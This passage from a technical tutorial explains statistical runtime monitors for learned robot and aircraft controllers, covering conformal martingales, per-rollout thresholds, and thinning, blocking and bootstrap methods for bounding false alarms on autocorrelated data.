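When each episode is tested as a whole, the frames within it can depend on one another in any way. For example, the controller can steer the aircraft back towards the centreline, and drizzle can affect every image. If the episodes are exchangeable, any fixed calculation that turns a whole episode into one number produces exchangeable numbers, since reordering the episodes only reorders the results. Conformal p-values and test martingales based on these numbers therefore need no correction for autocorrelation. This requires more data, because a taxi run of 400 frames counts as one observation.

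### Detect a shift over many episodes

The taxiing monitor from Luo and colleagues draws one image at random from each run of about 30 images. It pairs this image with one from an older run that it has held back, and a neural network guesses which of the two is newer. After n runs with Sₙ correct guesses, the capital is

Mₙ = exp(Sₙ) / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ,

which gives the factors of 1.46 and 0.54 in the first section. After each guess, the network also trains on the new run, so it can learn to recognise a change that nobody foresaw.

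In the main experiment, the network trained on simulated morning and afternoon runs and then received evening runs in order, starting at 5 pm. Over 100 trials, the capital reached 100 after 14.45 runs on average, close to the minimum possible of 13, so the network made very few wrong guesses. A conformal martingale that scored each image by its distance from the nearest earlier image took 161.18 runs on average and missed the shift in 34 trials. Measuring that distance between features from a pretrained network reduced the delay to 37.44 runs, with one miss.

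These delays matter because the aircraft consistently failed to taxi after about 6:20 pm. The recency monitor raised its alarm at 5:12 pm on average and the feature-based martingale at 5:30 pm. The plain conformal martingale raised its alarm at 7:25 pm, over an hour too late.

Luo and colleagues ran 300 no-shift trials, each with 200 new morning runs. The monitor raised two false alarms, after 44 and 57 runs. If every guess is a fair coin flip, the capital is between 100 and 146 when it crosses the threshold, which puts the true PFA between 0.68% and 1%. Two alarms in 300 trials is 0.67%, which is consistent with that range but only weakly confirms it, because a true rate of 2% would produce two or fewer alarms about 6% of the time. The trials also drew their runs from the same 1,000 simulated sequences, so they were not fully independent.

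Luo and colleagues intend the monitor for gradual changes, where the operator still has time to retrain the network or repair a sensor. It needs at least 13 episodes, so it can't stop an aircraft that is already leaving the runway. They also tested it on a floating robot that practises docking, and added one more white strip to the docking target after each run. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed to dock at run 30.

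Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, run several such martingales at once to find the cause of a shift. One monitors the camera images and another the system's outputs. If only the images change, the likely cause is a degraded sensor. If the outputs change too, the aircraft may be at an unfamiliar airport. The monitors identified added image noise after 14.92 runs on average and a new airport after 21.73, compared with 38.10 and 62.80 for conformal martingales.

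The false-alarm limits of the two martingales add up, so each threshold has to rise to 200 to keep the total at 1%. Diagnosing the cause of a shift is less reliable than detecting the shift, because in a closed loop a degraded camera also changes the steering. The outputs may then shift too, and the operator could mistake a bad sensor for a new airport.

### Make every guess fair given the past

Luo and colleagues' proof that the capital is a martingale assumes that the guesses are exchangeable and that each is right with probability one half, but these assumptions are not enough. If the result of one fair coin flip is copied forever, the sequence is either all heads or all tails. Its entries are exchangeable, because reordering them changes nothing, and each is heads with probability one half. But a bettor whose capital grows by 46% on every head will reach 100 after 13 entries in half of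 all such sequences, so the PFA is 50% instead of 1%.

The proof uses de Finetti's theorem to treat the guesses as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. It then averages over that bias as if the earlier guesses gave no information about it. In the copied sequence, the first entry reveals the bias completely. A valid proof needs the stronger condition that, given all earlier guesses, the next one is right with probability one half.

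The monitor can meet this condition by pairing each new run with a held-back run that it has never used before. Swapping those two runs leaves the joint distribution of all the runs unchanged, and the network's input doesn't show which of the two is new. The network therefore identifies the new run correctly half the time, whatever happened in earlier runs, so it can safely be trained on them.

The argument fails when a test reuses held-back runs. Luo and colleagues draw these runs at random from a fixed set. In their no-shift trials, the set was only part of 200 training runs, so any trial that lasted for all 200 new runs must have reused some held-back runs.

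Suppose, for example, that the monitor holds back a single image and the network always picks the brighter image as the newer one. If more than 62% of normal images are brighter than the held-back one, the network is right often enough for the capital to grow without limit. This happens with probability 38%, so the PFA is at least 38%.

A larger held-back set makes the problem much milder. The day-to-night experiment held back 213 images, so the brightness rule would typically be right about 48% or 52% of the time. At 52%, the limit on false alarms rises from 1% to about 2.1%. An engineer who has to defend the 1% figure should use each held-back run only once, which requires one held-back run for every new run.

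### Raise an alarm during an episode

To stop a single episode, the engineer needs a threshold that normal episodes rarely cross at any point. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for robot arms with learned controllers, where an episode is called a rollout.

Take N rollouts from normal operation, compute the score at every time step, and keep only the maximum from each rollout. To allow a false-alarm rate of α per rollout, sort the N maxima from smallest to largest and set the threshold at the one with rank

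(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A new rollout triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold. If all N + 1 rollouts are exchangeable, the new rollout's maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 maxima, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α.

With 19 rollouts and α = 5%, the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima, and a new rollout exceeds it with probability 1/20. This probability does not depend on the number of time steps per rollout. Limiting false alarms to 1% of braking runs therefore takes 99 calibration runs, compared with the 11,500 scores needed to correct for separate windows.

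The N + 1 in the formula matters when N is small. With 20 rollouts, the formula sets the threshold at the largest of the 20 maxima, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 4.8%. The ordinary 95% quantile is the second largest, which gives 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses this uncorrected quantile and therefore calls its error level approximate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses an uncorrected quantile, at 90%, but describes the method as conformal prediction. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) averages 32 thresholds, each fitted to a random half of the rollouts, and states a guaranteed rate. The ranking argument applies only to a single ranked maximum, so it does not establish a guarantee for an average of thresholds.

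### Choose what to keep from each rollout

STAC, the detector in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), summarizes a rollout with a running total instead of a maximum. The robot's controller predicts a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then predicts again. STAC measures how much the new prediction disagrees with the old one where they overlap in time, and adds up these disagreements over the rollout. The disagreements are never negative, so the total never falls. If the total crosses the threshold, it is still above it at the end, so calibrating on the final totals is enough to limit false alarms over the whole rollout.

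Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that a running total can detect jitter that is only slightly above normal but lasts throughout the rollout. But the total also grows with time. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that running totals detected failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer, and detected them late. Their detector, FIPER, adds up only the most recent scores. Using recent scores instead of a running total changes the detection delay but not the false-alarm bound.

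A constant threshold has a different weakness. Scores may rise during every normal grasp, and the threshold has to clear that peak, which makes the monitor insensitive for the rest of the task. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a threshold that changes over the course of the rollout. In outline, the method splits the calibration rollouts into two groups. The first gives the average score μ(t) at each time step and a scale s(t) for its normal variation. For each rollout in the second group, it finds the largest value of

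(score at time t − μ(t)) / s(t).

The threshold is then μ(t) + k × s(t), where k is a ranked value from this list. Each rollout in the second group still contributes one number, so the same proof applies. However, the first group no longer counts towards N. *ReAP* (2026), for example, uses about 30% of its successful rollouts for the average and scale, and 70% for the width. It claims no finite-sample guarantee and instead checks the false-alarm rate on separate rollouts.

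A threshold can also vary over time without any such proof. Römer and colleagues compare a constant threshold and a band of this kind with a third option, a separate quantile at each time step. They state that their bound does not cover the third option, because this option limits false alarms at each step but not over the whole rollout. Their main results still use it because it scored best on their combined measure of accuracy and speed. It flagged 35% of successful rollouts, compared with 16% for the band and 13% for the constant threshold. All three rates are above the nominal levels of 1% to 10%, but many of the test rollouts took place under deliberately changed conditions, which no calibration bound covers.

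FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores are too high at once, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertain actions. Requiring both can't increase false alarms, so each score's bound on the false-alarm rate still holds for the combination. If any one of several scores can trigger an alarm, the combined bound is the sum of the individual bounds. The Sentinel system combines STAC with a vision-language model that analyzes video of the robot, and either can stop the rollout. On a task in which robots cover an object with a cloth, each part alone raised false alarms in about 7% of successful rollouts, and the two together in 11%.

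*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calibrates two camera views separately, and its bound applies to each view on its own. With the wrist camera, the main model detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful rollouts. When the detector was trained from four different random seeds, the average false-alarm rate was 4.7%. A false-alarm rate measured on one trained detector therefore shouldn't be reported as the rate for another.

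Rollouts used to train the score should not also be used to calibrate its threshold. A network gives unusually low scores to data it has trained on, which makes the threshold too low for new rollouts. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires separate sets, but train and calibrate on the same set because it worked well in their experiments.

### Allow for an unlucky calibration set

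Like the frame-level rates in the previous section, the 5% false-alarm rate with 19 rollouts is an average over calibration sets. If the rollouts are independent, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 maxima fall below the 90th percentile of maxima for normal rollouts, in which case the monitor's true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

More rollouts reduce this risk even if the average rate stays at 5%:

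| Calibration rollouts | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Calibration sets with a true rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest maximum | 5% | 13.5% |
| 39 | 2nd largest | 5% | 8.8% |
| 99 | 5th largest | 5% | 2.5% |
| 199 | 10th largest | 5% | 0.4% |

An engineer who must guarantee a false-alarm rate for the specific monitor installed can also set a confidence level that accounts for the random choice of calibration rollouts. If the threshold is the largest of the rollouts' maximum scores, 59 rollouts give 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, and 299 give the same confidence for a limit of 1%.

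Published experiments often use far fewer rollouts. Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. With 10 rollouts and a constant threshold, the lowest level that the ranking argument supports is 1/11, or 9.1%. They average their results over ten nominal levels from 1% to 10%, but on the real tasks only the 10% level is achievable with a finite threshold. The band requires splitting those 10 rollouts into two groups, which leaves even fewer in each.

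### Switch to a fallback at the first alarm

The per-episode bound concerns only the first alarm, so it still holds if that alarm makes the aircraft brake or switch to a simpler controller.

Suppose an episode runs twice with the same gusts, light and sensor noise, once with alarms triggering the fallback and once with the monitor only recording. The runs are identical up to the first alarm, because the monitor does not affect the episode before then. The run with the fallback therefore has an alarm if and only if the record-only run does, and calibration limits the chance of an alarm there to α.

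This argument requires calibration episodes that ran to the end without intervention. It also requires that the fallback not affect the system's behavior before the alarm, but some fallbacks do. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the planner chooses only motions from which the robot could still reach a safe state if its perception failed. A drone, for example, must always be able to land. This changes normal flight even when there is no alarm, so the engineer has to record the calibration episodes with the same planner running.

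That paper bounds the rate of missed detections. It evaluates each calibration trajectory only at the moment when the perception error first becomes too large, which avoids analysing a series of correlated tests. If deployment differs from calibration, the bound worsens by the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The same penalty applies to false alarms. If the distribution of whole episodes changes by a total variation distance of 3%, a 5% limit on false alarms becomes 8%. That distance is hard to find, and the paper notes that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions.

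The bound does not cover a second alarm in the same episode, because scores that are normal under the fallback may be unusual under the original controller. The engineer would need a separate threshold, calibrated on episodes run under the fallback.

Discarding interrupted runs can also bias later calibration. Suppose the engineer recalibrates after every 19 uninterrupted runs and discards those that an alarm cut short. All the remaining maxima lie below the old threshold, so the new threshold is always lower. After five recalibrations, the average false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 26%, even if the aircraft and its surroundings had not changed. The engineer can avoid this by keeping each interrupted run in the ranking and recording its maximum as "above the old threshold". If the required rank falls among those runs, the threshold needs to rise, and the engineer needs new runs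 without intervention to find out how far.

### Check that the episodes are exchangeable

If a warehouse robot works all day without being reset, its log is one continuous episode. Cutting the log into 20-second pieces does not create exchangeable episodes, because each piece begins where the last one ended. Such a log needs the thinning and blocking methods in the next section.

Even separate episodes can share conditions. Suppose an engineer collects 19 taxi runs on one day, and the weather largely determines each run's maximum score. The next day's weather is as likely to raise scores as lower them, so the false-alarm rate on a new day is close to 50% instead of 5%. With 200 runs spread over ten days, a new day's score would still exceed those of all ten days about 9% of the time. The engineer therefore has to count days instead of runs.

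Luo and colleagues' no-shift trials don't test for this, because the simulator gave each run its own random start time, position and weather. Real aircraft that taxi one after another do so in similar weather. A network that trains after every run could learn to recognise the cloud cover and build up capital on an ordinary overcast day. Luo and colleagues suggest that a fleet could detect rapid changes by treating each robot as a separate episode. That would speed up detection, but robots at one airport share its weather, so the false-alarm limit would hold only if the older runs came from the same conditions.

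Hardware causes slower changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can invalidate a calibrated rate. If the null hypothesis allows for a year of wear, the calibration rollouts have to include that wear.

A new controller version or a new task needs new rollouts. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies its thresholds to tasks that were absent from calibration, and supports this by showing that scores on successful rollouts look similar across tasks. This is useful evidence about those tasks, but the bound does not extend to them.

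Xu and colleagues found that a detector's threshold can transfer badly to new conditions. They calibrated on a robot folding neatly placed towels, then gave it a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula nearby. Most of their detectors did worse with the original thresholds, and in some of the changed setups they flagged nearly every successful rollout. These flags are false alarms if the monitor is supposed to predict failure, but correct for a shift test, because the conditions had changed. Calibrating separately on successful rollouts from each setting helped, but an engineer can do that only for settings known in advance.

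### Match the bound to the promise

A 5% limit per episode does not limit the chance of a false alarm over a week of episodes. Suppose the episodes are independent and the threshold is the largest of N calibration maxima. The next m episodes pass without a false alarm only if the largest of all N + m maxima is among the first N, which has probability

N / (N + m).

With 19 calibration rollouts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 50% within the next 19 episodes and 84% within the next 100. Keeping that chance to 5% over 100 episodes would take 1,900 calibration rollouts.

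An ARL can be misleading here. Summing the same formula, N/(N + m), over all m gives the expected number of episodes to the first false alarm, and the sum is infinite. A few monitors dominate this average because their thresholds happen to be so high that they almost never raise an alarm, but half of all monitors raise a false alarm within 19 episodes.

Most of these robot monitors calibrate only on successful rollouts, so their bound doesn't cover failed ones. This suits a failure detector, which should raise an alarm when a rollout is failing. A shift test, however, has the null hypothesis that conditions are unchanged, and a robot can fail under unchanged conditions. In Römer and colleagues' block-stacking task, the robot succeeded in only 60% of rollouts under such conditions. A monitor that detected every failure and flagged 5% of successes would raise an alarm in 43% of these rollouts,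 and all of those alarms would be false if they were taken to mean that conditions had changed.

For a shift test, the engineer should calibrate the threshold on all normal rollouts, including those that fail. Including the failures raises the threshold, and in this example it rises so much that most ordinary failures would no longer trigger an alarm. An operator who needs warnings of both failures and shifts needs two thresholds, with a separate false-alarm figure for each.

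## Thin, block or batch a continuous stream

A warehouse robot that runs all day without a reset produces no episodes to rank. But a frame taken now helps little in predicting one taken much later. Probabilists call this fading of dependence mixing, and an engineer can use it to turn one long stream into nearly independent observations. Every method of doing so delays detection and requires the engineer to know how fast the dependence fades.

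### Keep every m-th frame

Thinning means keeping only every m-th frame. If a score is autoregressive with a coefficient of 0.9 per frame, neighbouring kept frames have a correlation of 0.9ᵐ, which first falls below 0.05 at m = 29. At 20 frames a second, that leaves one frame every 1.5 seconds. The k = 0.1 steering loop has a coefficient of 0.9 per second, so its kept frames would need to be 29 seconds apart.

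A correlation below 0.05 still matters for CUSUM. For the log-likelihood version with a threshold of 13.8, designed for a shift of one standard deviation, the remaining correlation of 0.047 cuts the ARL to about 30% of its value for independent data. Keeping every 44th frame lowers the correlation to just under 0.01 and raises the ARL to about three quarters of its value for independent data.

Thinning also slows detection. For an ARL of a million raw frames, the thinned CUSUM needs an ARL of only about 34,500 kept frames, so its threshold can drop to 10.4. It then detects the shift after about 21 kept frames, or 606 raw ones. Raising the threshold on the full stream instead, as described earlier, gives a delay of 524 frames. The full stream allows faster detection because the discarded frames contain information. In 100 seconds of video, the average of all 2,000 frames is as precise as an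 average of 105 independent frames, while the average of the kept frames is only as precise as an average of 63.

*Influence of the sampling interval, decision limit and autocorrelation* also argues against slow sampling. It shows that sampling more often and raising the CUSUM threshold suitably can greatly reduce false alarms without changing the rate of valid ones, even if the shorter interval causes moderate autocorrelation. Thinning therefore makes most sense for tests whose thresholds are hard to correct, such as conformal p-values and betting tests.

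Two kinds of stream can mislead an engineer who chooses m from the autocorrelation. If the robot repeats a 40-second cycle, the correlation may fall to zero after ten seconds and return to nearly one after forty, so the engineer should check every longer lag as well as the first one where the correlation is small. In the second kind, scores are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. For example, gusts may make a score swing widely for minutes at a time, to the left or right at random. The random direction keeps neighbouring scores uncorrelated, but a large score makes another large one likely. The autocorrelation of the squared scores would reveal this, but a guarantee requires a measure that covers every form of dependence.

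### Replace separated blocks with independent ones

The usual measure is the β-mixing coefficient. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) defines it by comparing two distributions. One is the actual joint distribution of everything up to frame 0 and everything from frame a onwards. The other keeps each part's distribution but makes the parts independent. β(a) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is zero if the parts are independent, and a stream is β-mixing if β(a) approaches zero as a grows.

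For a normally distributed autoregressive stream with coefficient r, β(a) is about rᵃ/π when rᵃ is small. With r = 0.9 and a gap of a = 29 frames, β(a) is about 0.015.

The coefficient is useful because of Berbee's lemma, which *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples (2021)* states. For any block that starts *a* frames after a given frame, we can construct a substitute block that has the same distribution, is independent of the stream up to that given frame, and differs from the real block with probability at most β(*a*).

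Now cut m blocks from the stream, with a gap of g frames between neighbours. Leave the first block alone and replace each of the others with a substitute, constructed so that all m blocks are independent. Each replacement differs from the original with probability at most β(g), so the chance that any of them differs is at most (m − 1)β(g). If none differs, the monitor makes exactly the same decisions on the real blocks as on the independent ones. Therefore

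P(false alarm on the real blocks) ≤ P(false alarm on independent blocks) + (m − 1)β(g).

*Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for High-Dimensional Functional Time Series (2026)* uses essentially this bound, with m in place of m − 1. The technique is usually credited to Yu (1994), and *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data (2023)* traces the underlying idea to Bernstein in 1927.

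The bound requires much longer gaps than the correlation alone would. An hour of video has 72,000 frames, and keeping every 29th leaves 2,483. The bound on how much dependence adds to the false-alarm probability is then 2,482 × 0.015, or about 37, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to one percentage point over an hour takes a gap of 96 frames, or 4.8 seconds, which leaves 750 frames. The steering loop would need a gap of 71 seconds, which leaves about 50 readings an hour.

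The error also accumulates, so a longer horizon requires a slightly longer gap; 124 frames would be enough for a whole day. With any fixed gap, though, the bound eventually becomes useless. At 96 frames it exceeds 100% after about 103 hours, so it can't be used to limit false alarms for all time, or to prove an ARL of more than about 52 hours, however high the threshold. The monitor's real ARL may be far longer.

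A stricter coefficient, φ(a), avoids the accumulation. It is the largest change that any past event, however rare, can make to the probability of a later event. If separate windows each have a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of an alarm in the next window is at most α + φ(g), whatever happened before. The first of Nguyen and Wang's bounds then gives an ARL of at least 1/(α + φ(g)) windows, with no limit on the horizon. However, φ equals 1 at every gap for a normally distributed autoregressive stream, because a sufficiently extreme position still affects the aircraft long afterwards. An engineer could use φ only after showing that such positions are impossible.

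The engineer can treat blocks of many frames like the episodes in the previous section and rank the maximum score of each new block among the maxima of the calibration blocks. The calibration blocks count towards m. With blocks of 100 frames and gaps of 96, however, the monitor ignores almost half the stream. To use all of it, the engineer can cut the stream into adjacent blocks and run one monitor on the odd blocks and another on the even ones. The even blocks then serve as gaps between the odd ones, and vice versa. Each monitor gets half the permitted false-alarm rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting (2025)* uses the same division into odd and even blocks to derive its guarantees for β-mixing data.

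### Thin the calibration set

Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, apply thinning to conformal prediction. They study data from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. Their method keeps every K-th of n calibration scores and sets a threshold by rank. A monitor that flags any new score above the threshold has a false-alarm rate, for a single new observation, of at most

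α + 2(n/K)β(K).

This version assumes that the chain has settled into its long-run distribution and that the calibration data are independent of the training data. If both datasets come from the same log, Zheng and Proutiere leave a gap between the datasets and add another error term.

A larger K reduces the dependence but leaves fewer scores. The K that makes the guaranteed range narrowest is roughly proportional to the chain's mixing time multiplied by the logarithm of n. The mixing time is the number of steps the chain takes to come within a fixed distance of its long-run distribution from any starting point. For an autoregressive score with a coefficient of 0.9 and 10,000 calibration frames, the formula gives K = 109. The dependence then adds only 0.06 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, but 92 scores remain, and a test at the 1% level requires at least 99. To get that many, the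 engineer would have to log about 11,000 frames, which takes nine minutes at 20 frames a second. For the steering loop, whose coefficient is 0.9 per second, logging enough data would take three hours.

Without thinning, the provable guarantee is much weaker. With a mixing time of 20 frames and 10,000 scores, their bound allows an error of 21 percentage points, but the errors in their experiments were far smaller. For each setting, including an autoregressive process with a coefficient of 0.9, they simulated 1,000 trajectories and tested the last point of each. Both methods approached the nominal rate as n grew. When few scores remained, thinning gave fewer false alarms than intended, but a small adjustment to the rank corrected this. The two methods also performed about equally well on exchange rates and electricity prices.

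Thinning therefore improves what the engineer can prove more than the actual failure rate for a single frame. This agrees with the earlier results on single-frame limits. The experiments measured how often individual predictions failed, so they don't show how long a monitor would run before its first false alarm.

### Average long batches

Batching uses every frame by cutting the stream into adjacent batches of m frames and testing the batch averages. Two neighbouring batches are dependent mainly because of the frames near their shared border. As m grows, the covariance between the batch sums levels off while the variance of each sum grows in proportion to m, so the correlation between neighbouring averages falls roughly as 1/m. With a coefficient of 0.9, the correlation is 0.63 for batches of 7 frames, 0.40 for 15, 0.10 for 58 and 0.01 for 483. Thinning reduces the correlation much faster,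 reaching 0.01 with a gap of 44 frames, but it discards the frames in between.

Averages of long batches are also closer to a normal distribution than single frames are. Runger and Willemain's chart uses batches just long enough to reduce the correlation between neighbouring averages to 0.10, then treats the averages as independent and normal.

Kim, Alexopoulos and colleagues, in *A distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart for autocorrelated data*, allow for the remaining dependence in the threshold instead. Their chart, DFTC, does not require the engineer to know the distribution of the scores. It keeps one running total for upward shifts and another for downward shifts. With scores measured in standard deviations from their normal mean, the upward total is

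Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − k),

and the chart raises an alarm when either total reaches h. The recommended k is 0.1. For a chosen ARL, the threshold h solves

(T/(2k²)) × (eˣ − 1 − x) = 2 × ARL, where x = 2k(h + 1.166√T)/T

and T is the autocorrelation time. The factor of 2 on the right allows for the two totals. For an ARL of 10,000, h is about 29 if the frames are independent and about 302 if T is 19, the value for a coefficient of 0.9.

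*New Control Charts for Monitoring Univariate Autocorrelated Processes and High-Dimensional Profiles* (Lee, 2011) compared these charts in simulations with a target ARL of 10,000. When the coefficient was 0.7, a CUSUM designed for independent data had an ARL of only 74, while DFTC had an ARL of 11,376. The next table gives the mean number of frames before an alarm when the coefficient is 0.9. The last column is for a version of DFTC that estimates the variance and autocorrelation time from 10,000 training frames. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* (Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2009) introduced this version.

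| Shift, in standard deviations | Runger–Willemain, batches of 58 | DFTC, batches of 7 | DFTC with estimated variance, single frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 11,051 | 11,668 | 11,567 |
| 0.25 | 5,359 | 1,728 | 1,838 |
| 0.5 | 1,816 | 755 | 747 |
| 1 | 307 | 352 | 339 |
| 2 | 69 | 167 | 158 |
| 4 | 58 | 83 | 77 |

All three charts meet the target. DFTC detects small shifts much faster, and the Runger–Willemain chart detects large ones faster, although it cannot raise an alarm until its first batch of 58 frames is complete. Estimating the variance barely worsens the average results here, but Lee drew a new training set for each of the 4,000 simulated runs, so the averages don't show how much individual monitors differ.

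The Runger–Willemain chart fails when the scores are not normally distributed. For an exponentially distributed score with a coefficient of 0.9, its ARL fell to 4,685, while DFTC's was 12,153. For customers' waiting times in a lightly loaded queue, its ARL was 408 and DFTC's was 9,236. Lee attributes this to batches long enough for their averages to be nearly uncorrelated but too short for those averages to be normally distributed. Camera-based scores such as reconstruction errors often have long upper tails, so their batch averages may not be normal even when they are uncorrelated.

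An ARL of 10,000 frames is also only 8.3 minutes of video. For an ARL of a million frames with T = 19, the formula gives a threshold of about 722, and DFTC would take about 800 frames, or 40 seconds, to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Lee's simulations did not test the formula at such a long ARL.

These charts test for a change in the mean. To detect a change in variability, Kim (2015) applies the same kind of CUSUM to variance estimates from separate batches.

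### Shuffle blocks instead of frames

Many shift tests compare a recent window with a reference sample and set the threshold by permutation. They pool the frames, shuffle them, split them into a new window and reference, and recompute the test statistic. After many shuffles, the 95th percentile of the recomputed statistics becomes the threshold for a 5% test. Shuffling single frames, as Cobb and Van Looveren's automatic calibration does, makes the threshold too low.

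Block permutation shuffles blocks of consecutive frames instead. Each block keeps its internal order, so shuffling preserves dependence that fades within a block but loses dependence across block borders. The block bootstrap draws blocks from the reference log with replacement and joins them into an artificial normal stream of any length. Running the complete detector on many such streams would correct Cobb and Van Looveren's calibration.

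The length of the blocks matters a great deal. Suppose an engineer tests the average of a long window at a nominal 5% and takes the limits from a block bootstrap with plenty of reference data. For a normally distributed autoregressive score with a coefficient of 0.9, the true false-alarm rates are:

| Block length, in frames | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 13% |
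| 50 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 6.2% |
| 200 | 5.6% |

Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence, but a log of a given length contains fewer of them. If the window is a single block and the reference sample has N blocks, block permutation ranks the new block among N + 1 blocks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1).

The wild bootstrap leaves every frame in its place. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, use it for kernel two-sample tests, which measure how similar pairs of observations are within each sample and between the samples. If the samples come from the same distribution, pairs within a sample should be no more similar than pairs across samples. To simulate this null hypothesis, the method multiplies each pair's contribution by two random weights, one for each observation. The weights follow their own autoregressive process:

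Wₜ = exp(−1/L) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − exp(−2/L)) εₜ,

where the εₜ are independent standard normal variables. Neighbouring frames get nearly equal weights, which preserves their dependence, while frames much more than L apart get nearly independent ones.

Chwialkowski and colleagues measured the false-positive rate of both methods at a nominal 5% level, with L = 20. Their first experiment used samples of 500 from a normal distribution, drawn either independently or by a Gibbs sampler, a simulation method whose successive draws are correlated. The second compared synthetic sounds of the same pitch at three pairs of sample sizes, ranging from 300 and 200 to 900 and 600.

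| Samples compared | Permutation of single observations | Wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and independent | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Independent and Gibbs | 52.8% | 5.2% |
| Gibbs and Gibbs | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| Sounds, three sample sizes | 97.0%, 96.5%, 99.5% | 14.5%, 12.0%, 11.4% |

The wild bootstrap removes most of the excess false alarms, but the rates for the sound data are still more than twice the nominal rate. The sound experiment used a different version of the weights, centred to average zero. That version also gave rates of 10% to 11% on the Gibbs samples. The theory guarantees the nominal rate only in the limit of large samples, with L growing more slowly than the sample size. It also assumes the two samples are independent, so an engineer should leave a gap between the reference log and the window.

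All of these resampling methods set the level of a single test, so a monitor that repeats the test every few seconds still has to account for the repetitions.

### Estimate how fast the stream mixes

For the variance of an average, the engineer can calculate a good block length. Short blocks underestimate the variance, and long blocks make the estimate noisy. For an autoregressive score with coefficient r and a log of n frames, the separate blocks that minimise the combined error have a length of about

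(2r/(1 − r²))^(2/3) × n^(1/3).

With r = 0.9 and 10,000 frames, the formula gives a block length of 96 frames. The variance estimate is then about 10% too low on average, with a random error of about 14%. More complicated scores have no simple formula, but the engineer can increase the block length until the estimated variance levels off.

The gap in the coupling bound is harder to choose because it requires knowing β. McDonald and colleagues gave the first method for estimating β from a single stationary record. It uses histograms to compare how often pairs of short segments occur *a* frames apart with how often they would if the segments were independent. The number of bins grows rapidly with the number of variables and the segment length, so the method suits a single score much better than a whole image. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time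 (2024)* gives a simpler version for finite-state chains, which counts pairs of states in a thinned record.

Such estimates are far too noisy for the small coefficients the coupling bound requires. At a gap of 96 frames, β has to be about 0.000013, and an hour of video gives 750 thinned frames. If the engineer sorts the scores into ten equally common bins, the counting method returns about 0.13 on average even when the frames are independent, which is 10,000 times the required value. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of frames, so collecting more data is not a practical solution.

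Two other methods need fewer assumptions but don't solve this problem, because neither gives the record length needed for an accurate estimate. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process (2021)* gives estimates of β that converge to the true value for any stationary ergodic process (one whose long-run averages match its probabilities). Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, does the same for the sum of the φ coefficients, and the estimate grows without limit if the true sum is infinite.

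Engineers measure the dependence at short lags and extrapolate. Zheng and Proutiere fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the autocorrelations and found a decay rate of 0.57 per minute for exchange-rate returns and 0.78 per hour for electricity prices. They assumed that β decays at the same rate. That assumption is reasonable if one process causes all the dependence, but the fit can't detect a slower process whose effect is small at short lags.

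A confidence interval for the mixing time would be more convincing than an extrapolation. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gives the first such interval that needs only one record and no prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. The method applies to chains that have finitely many states and look statistically the same when run backwards. A robot that always picks up a box before putting it down does not meet the second condition.

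Hsu and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate the mixing time to within a constant factor until it has seen each state, on average, about as many times as there are steps in the chain's relaxation time. The relaxation time is closely related to the mixing time. If it is three hours and dense fog occurs 1% of the time, then in the hardest cases the engineer would need about three hours of fog, and therefore about 300 hours of data.

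### When the gap misses slow changes

The most likely mistake is to choose the gap from the vehicle's motion alone when weather, daylight or traffic also affects the score. In the earlier example, steering causes 90% of the score's variance, and daylight, with a time constant of one hour, causes the other 10%. A short log shows only the steering, so an engineer who applies the coupling calculation to it would choose a gap of 71 seconds.

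At that gap, the dependence from steering is almost gone, but kept readings still have a correlation of 0.098 because they share the same daylight. Increasing the gap to ten minutes lowers the correlation only to 0.085. If the engineer averages the 50 readings from an hour and tests the average at a nominal 5%, the true false-alarm rate is 36%. The coupling bound also fails, because a correlation of 0.098 means β is at least 0.03, so the error term for 50 readings is about 1.5, not the 0.01 the engineer calculated.

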